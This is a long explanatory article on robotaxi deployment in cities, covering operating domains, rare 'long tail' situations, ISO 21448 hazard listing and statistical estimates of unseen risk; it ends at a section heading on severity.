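# Deploying self-driving taxis in cities: rare situations and the cost of small errors

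## How a driverless taxi service works and where rare situations enter

A robotaxi is a taxi that operates without a human driver on board, only in certain places and conditions. The passenger books it on a phone, and an automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, does all the driving from pickup to drop-off. Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. As of late 2026, several companies run such services, mainly in the United States and China.

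Most city driving is routine, and self-driving taxis handle it well. But each car also keeps encountering situations that are new to it, and a small error, such as stopping a metre late or pulling out a second early, can kill someone.

### Levels and limits

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. Level 2 systems, such as those sold for highway cruising, control both steering and speed, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. A Level 3 system needs no constant supervision in the conditions it is meant for, though someone must still sit in the driver's seat and take over when the car signals. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's cars, the car does all the driving under certain conditions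 with no human supervision. Level 5 would cover all conditions, but IIHS notes that no such vehicle exists.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most here because it removes the person who used to deal with surprises. A robotaxi passenger may be asleep, drunk or unable to drive, and some cars have no controls to take over. Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs a carriage with two rows of inward-facing seats and no human controls, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. So when a Level 4 car cannot continue safely, it must put itself into a stable state, usually a stop, which engineers call the minimal risk condition.

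The "certain conditions" of Level 4 are called the operating domain (in standards, the operational design domain). It covers the places, roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the system has approval to drive, and it changes often. In late October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Three weeks later, the company paused all freeway driving, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

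A company can use the operating domain to keep its cars off freeways or out of the snow, but a water main can still burst on a street within that domain.

### One ride past some roadworks

Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger across town and reaches a kind of roadwork that human drivers see all the time. A crew has dug up one lane of a two-lane street, and a worker at each end holds a paddle that reads STOP on one side and SLOW on the other. The workers use the paddles to let traffic from each direction take turns in the remaining lane.

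The car first senses its surroundings. Cameras record colour and lettering. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and keeps working in fog. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Many cars also compare this data with a high-definition map of lanes, kerbs and signs that the company made beforehand. "Anything that confounds those modalities is a problem," Russell Ong of the data-labelling firm iMerit told Tech Brew in February 2026, and the paddle can confound most of them. Low sun behind the worker washes out the letters. When the worker turns the paddle edge-on, it reflects almost nothing back to the lidar. The month-old map shows two open lanes and no sign.

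Next the software groups the raw data into objects, each with a type, a position, a size and a speed. It may label the paddle "stop sign" and the worker "pedestrian". Both labels are correct, but they don't show that the worker is using the paddle to control traffic. A driver at a fixed stop sign stops, gives way and then goes, whereas a driver facing a paddle waits until the worker turns it. An engineer might also reasonably add a filter that drops any sign missing from the map, because stop signs appear on billboards and T-shirts too. That filter would drop the paddle, and the software would register only a pedestrian standing at the kerb.

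The system then predicts what nearby road users will do. For each one, it forecasts several possible paths over the next few seconds and gives each path a probability. A person standing at the edge of the lane, facing traffic, looks a lot like someone about to cross, so the car may wait for a crossing that never happens. The oncoming cars are more dangerous. The far worker has just waved them into the only open lane, towards the robotaxi, but a model that learned from ordinary streets will forecast that they stay on their own side.

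Then the planner generates candidate paths, scores them for collision risk, traffic law, progress and comfort, and passes the best one to the steering and brakes. This cycle repeats many times a second. To get past the hole, the car has to cross the centre line. If the planner's rules forbid this, the car waits behind the cones while a queue builds up. If they allow it, and the system has mistaken the paddle for an ordinary stop sign, the car stops, finds the lane clear for the moment, and pulls out into the traffic that the far worker has just released. This happens because the system misinterpreted one word that the cameras read correctly, even though every component worked roughly as its engineers intended.

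The car can also request remote assistance, in which human staff answer queries from the car or suggest a path without steering it continuously. A person watching the video would understand the paddle at once, but the worker holding it might turn it before the answer arrived. A bigger problem is that the car sends a request when its software can't determine what to do, so if it misreads the paddle with high confidence, it drives on without requesting help.

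### The long tail

This is hard because the paddle is only one of a very large number of rare situations. These situations are called the long tail, and together they make up much of the risk. In an invented example with 10,000 kinds of rare situation, each occurring once every 10 million miles, a car would meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drove 100 miles a day would meet 400 a day.

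An edge case is a situation missing or under-represented in what the system was trained and tested on. People in the industry often use the phrase more loosely, for anything odd. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. The same article excludes school buses because they are relatively common, even though Waymo's cars have had trouble with them. For making the car safe, that seems backwards, because how strange a scene looks to a person is a poor guide to how well the training data covers it. A car that steers around any object it can't name may pass the disco ball safely but drive into oncoming traffic because of a road worker's ordinary paddle.

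Olson's distinction between two kinds of edge case holds up well. Some, like the disco ball, are hard to perceive, and he thinks general-purpose vision software handles those fairly well. Others depend on what people are doing and why, and he finds those trickier. The paddle is mostly the second kind.

Ong said that executives would be comfortable if the required reliability were 99.9%, but that carmakers have learned it is closer to 99.997%. He gave no unit, and his firm sells edge-case data, so the figure gives only a sense of scale. Waymo completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. If the unit were rides, 500,000 rides would include 500 failures at 99.9% and 15 at 99.997%.

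### Two design choices

The ride above used a modular system, in which separate components recognise, predict and plan, each passing its output to the next. The alternative is an end-to-end design, in which a single neural network learns to turn sensor data into a driving path.

In a modular car, the planner gets information about the street only through the list of objects. If the list has no entry for "worker directing traffic", the planner can't respond to one, however clear the video was. But an engineer can open the log afterwards, find the line that reads "stop sign", and fix the error. An end-to-end network doesn't have to pass information through such a list, so the worker's posture or a wave of the hand can affect the path directly. However, after a wrong move there may be no object list to inspect, and retraining the network on paddles can change how it behaves in other situations.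 Engineers can also combine the two approaches by training a network end to end and having it output objects along the way for checking.

Supporters of end-to-end designs expect them to handle rare situations better. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that they equip the vehicle with more reasoning. Olson argued that a car that learns by rote needs hundreds of millions of miles of data, while one with some model of how people behave needs far less. The argument is plausible, but neither of them offered measurements, and Olson has a product to sell. The industry has moved toward these designs anyway. Huxiu describes end-to-end networks, along with models that combine vision, language and driving actions, as a basic requirement for competing that no longer sets one company apart.

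The other choice is about sensors. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo and Zoox add lidar and radar. The arguments for using only cameras are that people drive by sight, road signs are made for eyes, and cheap hardware allows more cars. But different sensors fail in different conditions. When low sun washes out the worker in the camera image, lidar still detects a person-sized shape at 30 metres, while a camera-only car has to estimate distance from the washed-out image. The price argument has also weakened. Baidu's RT6 robotaxi, which carries lidar, cost 204,600 yuan in 2024 (under $30,000), 60% less than the previous model, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

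More sensors would not help the car interpret the paddle, though. IIHS points out that, unlike Waymo, other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so crash rates can't yet settle the dispute.

### Who runs these services in late 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It reportedly aims to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Sources give different counts of the places it serves, with 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), 15 metropolitan areas in October (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*) and 13 operating areas in the company's own November figure.

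Waymo's cars are spread very unevenly across cities. Bloomberg estimates that there are more than 1,200 in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). A situation peculiar to Denver will therefore take much longer to show up in Waymo's data than one peculiar to San Francisco. California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, and Waymo drives nearly half its miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Those empty miles expose people on the street to the cars as much as any other miles do.

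Tesla is harder to measure. It serves eight cities in Texas and Florida. It also runs cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, but drivers supervise them, so they are not robotaxis in the sense used here. A crowd-sourced tracker puts the fleet above 1,300 cars, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Kothari also found it unclear whether the ten million miles include supervised driving. Some of them probably do, because TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* gave a headline figure of one million unsupervised miles around the time the Cybercab entered service in September. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo drives about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla's robotaxis.

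Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, exempted it from the rules that require human controls. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. By November, Zoox had driven over 3 million miles and carried nearly a million passengers across four markets, according to The Las Vegas Focal's *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026). Its cars are also on the Uber app in Las Vegas, which Uber's chief executive called the first US city where Uber riders can reach two fully driverless partners, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026). The other partner appears to be Motional, a Hyundai subsidiary.

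The best-known service in China is Baidu's Apollo Go. It had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026 and driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's quarterly results. The city count somewhat overstates its reach, since Huxiu found that it includes places where the cars are only testing as well as places with fully driverless service. In Wuhan, long its showcase, Apollo Go suspended commercial rides after many cars stopped abnormally in late March, and it is restoring the service in stages. Pony.ai and WeRide are the other large Chinese operators. Huxiu counts over 4,000 robotaxis in China.

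### The order of the work

An operator launching a driverless taxi service in a new city starts by listing the situations its cars could meet there and estimating how many the list misses. It then judges how badly each could end, because a misread stop paddle deserves more effort than a misread parking sign. Next, it finds examples of the rare situations, trains the car on them, tests the car before it meets them on the road, and designs what the car does when it still doesn't understand. Only then can it sensibly decide whether the service is safe enough to open. After opening, the operator has to compare the service's crashes with those of human drivers, correct each failure in every car at once, and keep the public's trust when a rare failure makes the news. In practice, these steps repeat, because a new kind of failure on the street should be added to the original list.

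## Listing the situations a city can produce, and estimating what the list misses

A hazard list for a driverless taxi sets out the situations in which the car could do something dangerous even though nothing on it has broken. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as failed brakes and dead sensors. Misreading a handheld stop sign falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers systems that work as built but were incompletely specified, or whose perception or decisions aren't good enough for the street they are on. It also covers foreseeable misuse and remote assistance that could lead the car into danger, but not cyberattacks.

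### Building the list

Each entry on the list should trace how the harm would come about. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard's chain of causes, in which a triggering condition in the street activates a weakness in a component, the component's output goes wrong, and the car may then behave dangerously. In the paper's example, a vision network fails to recognise a sign ordering drivers to stop because the sign resembles nothing in its training data, and the car drives on. If the network instead mistakes the sign for another that also means stop, the car stops and no hazard arises. Tracing the whole chain also helps in choosing a fix, because a network that misses a stop sign due to a gap in its training data needs a different fix from one that misses it because somebody stuck a patch on the sign to cause the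 error.

A team can find entries for the list by breaking the operating domain into attributes. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes five groups of triggering conditions that one project used: the environment (weather, light, road surface), the infrastructure, communication and other interference, other road users, and the car's own behaviour. For a city, the team might turn these into ten attributes: road layout, surface, weather, light, traffic control, the nearest road user, what that person is doing, what they are wearing or carrying, what blocks the view, and the car's own manoeuvre. The team gives each attribute a set of values and combines them into scenes. One scene might be a large junction at dusk, in the rain, with the signals dark after a power cut and a police officer in a black coat waving traffic through. For each scene, the team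 asks what a careful driver would do and what the system could misinterpret.

The list also needs a rough estimate of how often each scene occurs. Multiplying the frequencies of separate conditions gives the wrong estimate if the conditions are related. Suppose the sun is low and straight ahead for 5% of driving time, and children are crossing near a school for 1% of it. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 0.05% of the time. But if school starts around sunrise in winter, and the sun is low and straight ahead during 30% of the crossing time, they coincide 0.3% of the time, six times as often. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) states that ISO 21448 requires developers to take such dependence into account.

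Crash records can add situations that nobody making the list would have thought of. The University of California study *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic* used language models to read the written accounts in NHTSA's crash data for automated driving systems. One method flagged risky phrases and unusual events, while the other extracted structured facts from each account and clustered the crashes to isolate odd groups. The unusual crashes more often involved strange behaviour by the other party, people outside vehicles, anomalies in the road, and the automated system disengaging. These categories make good prompts for a listing session. However, crash records include a situation only after it has led to a crash. Records of human crashes also miss things that confuse only software, such as a stop sign printed on a T-shirt, because people don't crash over them.

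Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, describes several local customs he knows in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Residents put out chairs to reserve parking spaces, families walk to worship on Friday evenings, and students run across a busy road from the bus a few minutes before class. In the "Pittsburgh Left", a driver turning left goes ahead of the oncoming traffic when the light changes. Most of these examples would not appear in any table of weather and road types. A team new to a city would probably learn more about them from an afternoon with bus drivers and crossing guards than from another month of combining attributes.

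### Ten billion scenes

Ten attributes with ten values each give ten billion combinations. An engineer who reviewed one a minute, without sleeping, would need about 19,000 years.

Many of the combinations are impossible or dull, such as snow in Phoenix in July, and a team can discard them. It can also settle for covering pairs of attributes. Ten attributes form 45 pairs with 100 combinations of values each, and about 120 well-chosen scenes can include all 4,500 combinations. This is sensible, and it will catch trouble that arises from two conditions together, such as low sun and a wet road, but it won't reliably catch trouble that requires four or five.

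Unfortunately, the right action often does depend on four or five ordinary things at once. Koopman points out that any respectable training set will include people, poles and stop signs. The car must stay stopped when a crossing guard holds out a stop paddle, but should disregard the paddle when it hangs at the guard's side, perhaps upside down. It must obey a stop sign that sticks out from a school bus and ignore one folded against the bus. A student at the kerb may have a stop sign on a backpack. A team can tick off "stop sign", "pedestrian" and "school" on its list, and its car may still do the opposite of what it should in these scenes.

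Ten is not a natural stopping point for the attributes either. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at Bosch, argue that nobody can specify an operating domain in full detail. An abstract description of a junction lists its lanes, lights and traffic. A description for a camera system must also cover illumination, colour and texture, and at the level of individual pixels the combinations are practically infinite. The written domain is therefore always a coarse summary, and the team relies on driving in varied real conditions to pick up the details it leaves out. New attributes also appear without notice. When electric scooters appeared, many detection datasets had no category for them, and the team notes that a network would generally have classified the rider as a pedestrian. A path prediction that assumed walking pace would then have been wrong.

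### Kinds of edge case

Koopman sorts edge cases by where they lie relative to the training data, which he pictures as dots on a chart, with one cluster for dry days and another for wet days. A damp road after rain falls between the clusters, and the software may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, so the software has no nearby data to extrapolate from. Oil or sand spilled on a dry road belongs to dry-day driving but is so rare that the data contains no example. The last kind of edge case is a new combination of familiar things, like the crossing guard's lowered paddle.

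How a team prepares for a situation depends on what kind it is. The team can film damp roads next week, and it can keep its cars off the road when ice is forecast. Spilled oil is too rare to wait for, so the team would have to stage or simulate it. Combinations of conditions are hard to think of in the first place.

Engineers also use the term "corner case", which is easy to confuse with "edge case". Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, use "corner case" for a combination of normal operating conditions, such as ice, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the road. Even an alarming combination is an edge case only if the car needs special design work to handle it. A light haze that no human driver would remark on is an edge case if it makes the perception system fail. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble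 detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor roadworks.

Koopman goes further and says any mistake the car makes is by definition an edge case, unless an equipment defect caused it. That definition is too broad. A car with the map filter from the roadworks example will ignore a paddle no matter how many paddles were in the training data. If the team calls that an edge case, it will collect more video when it should delete the filter.

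### Known and unknown, hazardous and harmless

ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether they make the developer's system behave dangerously. The examples below are invented.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A stop paddle, after the team has found that the car takes it for a fixed sign | A red light on a dry afternoon |
| **Unknown** | The same paddle, before anyone had noticed the problem | A man with a disco ball, whom the car would pass safely although nobody has checked |

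For known hazardous situations, ISO 21448 (usually abbreviated as SOTIF) requires the team to evaluate the risk explicitly and change the system until their probability is acceptable. The team can't do that for hazards it doesn't know about, so the standard requires statistical evidence that the remaining risk from them is low enough. A team can gather such evidence by, for example, randomly varying the parameters of scenes and looking for failures. The standard doesn't set target figures, such as how many hazardous scenarios may remain or how probable they may be. Instead, it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk, according to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). Two companies can therefore both follow the standard and still have quite different levels of risk from unknown hazards.

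Diagrams of this scheme usually draw the four groups as areas, with the unknown hazardous area shrinking as work goes on. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area represents how many scenarios it contains, not their risk. A team might find and fix 900 of 1,000 unknown hazards, all of them minor ones such as clipped kerbs and blocked driveways, while the remaining 100 include one in which the car fails to see a child.

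Situations also move between the groups. A software update or a new traffic law can turn a harmless scene into a hazardous one. The standard therefore requires the developer, before releasing the cars, to set up a process for monitoring them in service, so that newly discovered hazards lead to a new evaluation.

The procedure is to find a triggering condition, fix the system, add the scenario to the catalogue, and repeat. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) warn that if the tail of triggering events is heavy enough, finding a sufficient share of the unknown hazards may cost more than any developer can afford. Whether they are right depends on how many kinds of surprise there are and how often each occurs, which a team can partly estimate from its own records.

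### What a log of surprises reveals

Suppose a fleet has logged 100 surprises, meaning events the team had not prepared the car for, and that surprises come in N equally likely kinds. The next surprise is of a new kind only if all 100 earlier ones were of other kinds, which has probability (1 − 1/N)¹⁰⁰.

| Number of kinds (N) | Chance that the next surprise is new | Kinds that appear exactly once in the log, on average |
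|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 0.00003 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 91 |
| 100,000 | 0.999 | 99.9 |

Suppose two teams have done the same amount of driving and logged the same number of events. A team whose city can produce ten kinds of event has almost certainly met them all, but a team whose city can produce 100,000 kinds has learned almost nothing about what it will meet next.

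No real team knows N, but it can count the kinds of surprise that have appeared exactly once, which is the right-hand column of the table. To estimate the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind, the team can divide that count by the total number of surprises. Here the total is 100, and the result nearly matches the middle column. This method is called the Good-Turing estimate, which *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces to work by Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

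This works because any surprise in the log, had it arrived last, would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the log. So the share of surprises whose kind appears exactly once is the share that would have been new if they had arrived last. A kind with probability p appears exactly once among n surprises with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that the kind is absent from the first n − 1 surprises and appears in the next. Adding this up over all the kinds, which don't have to be equally likely, gives the average chance of something new after n − 1 surprises.

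An invented log of 100 surprises contains 37 kinds, of which 22 appear once, 8 appear twice, 4 appear three times, and three common ones appear 10, 15 and 25 times. The 22 kinds seen once give an estimate of 22/100, so about a fifth of future surprises will be of kinds that are not on the list. If the fleet meets one surprise every 50,000 miles and drives 4 million miles a week, it meets 80 a week, and 17 or 18 of those will be new to the team. This weekly estimate is much more useful to a manager than the number of hazards identified so far.

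The estimate gives the chance that the next surprise is new, which is different from the number of kinds that exist, and different again from the number that will appear over the coming year. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) observes that people sometimes confuse how much one could discover with how much one will. Its example is software, where counting the bugs in a program is one problem and predicting how many will show up in a given period is another. An operator planning an expansion mainly cares about the coming year. For that there is the Good-Toulmin estimate. If the fleet collects a further t times as many surprises as it already has, the expected number of new kinds is

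tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

where Φ₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared once, Φ₂ the number that have appeared twice, and so on. For the invented log, doubling the number of surprises (t = 1) gives 22 − 8 + 4 − 1 + 1 + 1, or 19 new kinds.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) notes that the formula performs well up to t = 1 and can become unstable beyond that. With t = 3, the kind that appeared 25 times in the invented log contributes 3²⁵ to the sum, and the formula predicts more than 800 billion new kinds from another 300 surprises. Statisticians have smoother versions that avoid this, but a log from a small fleet is still a poor basis for predicting what a much larger one will run into. Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet, which would mean predicting from the current log what five times as many cars will encounter over the same length of time.

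Even the simpler estimate is unreliable when the log is small. Vipulanandan and colleagues give an example in which a language model answered one question 15 times. Its answers fell into six groups, three of which appeared only once, so the estimate was 3/15, or 0.20, against a true value of 0.21 in their set-up. If one of those three answers had come up a second time, in place of one occurrence of the most common answer, the estimate would have dropped to 0.13. The researchers propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards one half when kinds seen only once dominate the sample. In 360 experiments on artificial data and large bodies of text, none of them involving driving, the correction mostly made the results steadier.

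No method can reliably estimate the unseen share for every possible distribution, a result that *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites. A reliable estimate therefore needs some assumption about the shape of the tail that comes from outside the data.

The estimate also assumes that surprises are independent draws from a fixed mix, and driving breaks both assumptions. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that surprises arrive together, as with costumes at Halloween, a blizzard over a whole city, or a clock change that affects every car in the same second. If 50 cars report costumed pedestrians on one night, the log gains 50 entries but no kinds seen only once, so the estimated share of unseen surprises falls although the city is no better understood. Counting the whole night as one event mostly fixes this. A change of city or season is a bigger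 problem because it changes the mix itself, so a log from Phoenix, however long, can't provide an estimate of how many surprises a Denver winter holds.

The estimate depends even more on how the team defines a kind of situation. It is 1 if every scene counts as its own kind, since every entry is then a one-off, and 0 if everything goes under "object in road". A team under pressure to open can therefore lower its estimate without lying, by merging categories. It should fix the categories before it counts, and anyone judging the result should ask to see them. The log also holds only the surprises that somebody noticed. If a car runs a stop paddle when the lane is empty, there may be no record of it.

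### The heavy-tail ceiling

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds to examine what happens if the team fixes everything it finds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developer drives a billion test miles, which Koopman put at about 25 round trips on every road on Earth.

Suppose a world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring on average once every 100 million miles. In a billion-mile test, the car encounters each kind about ten times. With luck, the team corrects every failure these reveal, and the car can then handle all 100 kinds.

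The other world has 100,000 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once every 100 billion miles. The billion-mile test still produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, so the team has seen only 1% of the kinds that exist. After the team fixes all of those, the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million, a 1% improvement.

Koopman calls this the heavy-tail ceiling. In his second world, the fleet would have to drive about 69 billion miles to encounter half of the kinds of surprise and so halve the rate of surprises. At 4 million miles a week, that would take about 330 years. This estimate is slightly optimistic because it assumes that every repair works and breaks nothing else.

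Neither world is realistic, because some kinds of surprise turn up every month and others once in a generation. A common way to model this is a power law, in which the frequency of each kind is proportional to a power of its rank. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, uses a power law in which the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i¹·²⁵. Under that law, the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind falls roughly in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the number of surprises so far, so halving it takes 2⁵, or 32, times as many surprises. Early repairs help a lot because they deal with the common kinds, and later ones help less and less. A team would see rapid progress for a year or two and could easily extrapolate it too far.

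It is an open question how heavy the tail of city driving is, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. An operator can get some idea by plotting the Good-Turing estimate as its miles add up. If the estimate falls steadily within one city under fixed categories, the operator is still some way from the point where more driving stops helping. If the estimate has levelled out at 0.2 while repairs continue, more of the same driving will not help much.

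### Rare for a driver, routine for a fleet

A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 8,000 years, on average, to encounter a situation that arises once every 100 million miles. Waymo said in March 2026 that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would encounter such a situation about every 25 weeks. If there are 100 kinds of situation that rare, it would encounter one of them every couple of days. If mileage grows in step with the planned fivefold expansion, it would encounter each kind about every five weeks.

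As the number of cars grows, something goes wrong somewhere more often, even though the risk to a passenger on any one ride stays the same. A frequency of only once in 100 million miles is then no longer a reason to leave a situation off the list.

Development data can miss rare situations. Koopman and Wagner consider a developer with 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 million miles of road testing. If situations arise at random, one that occurs once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. Waymo has the largest driverless record, with 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) through June 2026. A situation that occurs once in a billion miles still has about a three-in-four chance of being absent from those miles.

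### The curse of rarity

A related difficulty would remain even if there were few enough kinds of rare situations to list. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng at the University of Michigan describe it in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), where they complain that people talk about the "long-tail challenge" without defining it. Their more exact idea is that safety-critical events are so improbable that most of the available data carries little information about them, and the amount of data needed grows dramatically as the events get rarer.

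If a city had only one dangerous situation, which appeared in one of every million recorded scenes, a complete hazard list would have one entry. Even without a long tail of different hazards, a team that recorded a million scenes could expect only one example to study. This problem, the curse of rarity, also makes training on such data slow and testing on ordinary roads inefficient.

Liu and Feng contrast the problem of rarity with the older "curse of dimensionality", which concerns the number of variables. Pinning down an unknown function of d variables to within an error ε can take on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ measurements. For ten variables and an error of a tenth, that is ten billion, which is also the number of scenes that ten attributes with ten values each produce. City driving has both problems, because its many variables create a huge number of combinations and each dangerous combination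 rarely occurs. Liu and Feng consider the two together to be the root of the so-called long tail.

Human drivers have a fatal crash about once every 100 million miles, so a team that learns only from deaths, or only from crashes, will have very few events to learn from. Liu and Feng argue that the informative events must include near misses, because they show what worked as well as what failed. They admit that deciding which events to include is hard. A team that wants to log near misses has to define "near" in advance, for example as passing within half a metre of a pedestrian at more than 15 miles an hour, and any such rule will miss events like a car running a stop paddle when nobody was coming.

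### Can good categories make the tail finite?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that the long tail is huge but argue that it is "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools to point at it". Their tool is Meteor, an AI agent at Mobileye that searches millions of hours of driving video using descriptions written by another model. When the driving software fails on a clip, Meteor proposes a cause in plain language, searches for other clips that fit the description, and checks whether the software fails on those too. If it does, the failure becomes a named class. Their examples include pedestrians spilling out of a bus, loose rubbish in the road and an aeroplane on the road.

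Suppose Koopman's 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 classes of 100 kinds each. Each class would then come up once every billion miles on average, and a car would encounter about 63% of the classes in a billion-mile test. If fixing how the car handles one kind also fixed how it handles the rest of that class, the car would then average 2.7 million miles between surprises, compared with 1.01 million if the team fixed kinds one by one.

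A useful class has to be narrow enough that one response is right for every member, and broad enough that its members recur. "Person with a stop sign" is too broad, because it contains the road worker, the crossing guard with a lowered paddle and the student with the backpack, and the car should respond differently to each. Some of Meteor's classes avoid this problem by describing a fault in the software rather than a type of scene, and there may well be far fewer faults in a system than scenes in a city. One such class was a suspected failure to detect people unless the head, torso and legs were all visible. That fault would account for failures to detect people behind a car's bonnet, in draped clothing or at the edge of the picture.

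But the Mobileye post is weak evidence that the tail can be enumerated. It doesn't give the number of classes Meteor has found or show whether the discovery of new ones is slowing down, and Mobileye has a commercial interest in the answer. Meteor also starts from failures on footage the company already has. It can generate artificial variations of a scene it has named, but only after a person or a system has come across the fault. A developer could test the claim with fairly little work by fixing the classes, holding back all the footage from one city, and counting how many of the failures there fit no existing class. Finding hardly any would support the claim, while finding that a fifth fit no class would show that the categories had made the list tidier but not complete.

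### People meet novelty too

Human drivers manage without a list of hazards. Koopman describes seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. He could have driven between them, but something felt off, so he slowed down. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. If he had kept going, he would have snagged the leash and dragged the dog and possibly its owner.

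No reasonable team would have listed "invisible cable between pedestrian and dog", and Koopman didn't need it to be listed. This is the best argument against treating a complete list as a condition for safety. A car that reliably slowed down whenever a scene didn't make sense would get through many unlisted situations. Koopman drew much the same conclusion in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), where he wrote that cars would need some way to detect that they are encountering a surprise.

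The hard part is detecting that a situation is unfamiliar. Koopman says that machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in exactly the situations they were not trained for, so the feeling that made him brake is what software is worst at reproducing. Mistakes can also spread more widely in a fleet. Most of 1,000 human drivers who meet the same strange scene will judge it correctly, but 1,000 cars with identical software may all make the same mistake, and may make it on the same evening if the cause is a blizzard or a holiday.

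Still, human drivers kill people even in situations that are on every list, such as a red light or a wet bend. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. The cars must have met plenty of situations that no engineer had written down, and they evidently got through most of them without serious harm. Those miles can't show how the cars would behave in a situation that comes up once in a billion miles, and a growing fleet will drive that far fairly soon.

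## Judging how much harm a small error can do

Engineers have to rank a hazard list with thousands of entries, but ranking by frequency alone puts the wrong entries at the top. Suppose a robotaxi stops a metre past the pickup point on one ride in 1,000 and pulls out in front of oncoming traffic on one ride in 10 million. At 500,000 rides a week, the first error would happen 500 times a week and the second about once every 20 weeks, but any sensible team would work on the second first. Engineers therefore rate an error's severity, meaning how bad the harm would be if it led to a crash, separately from its frequency.

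### Severity, exposure and controllability

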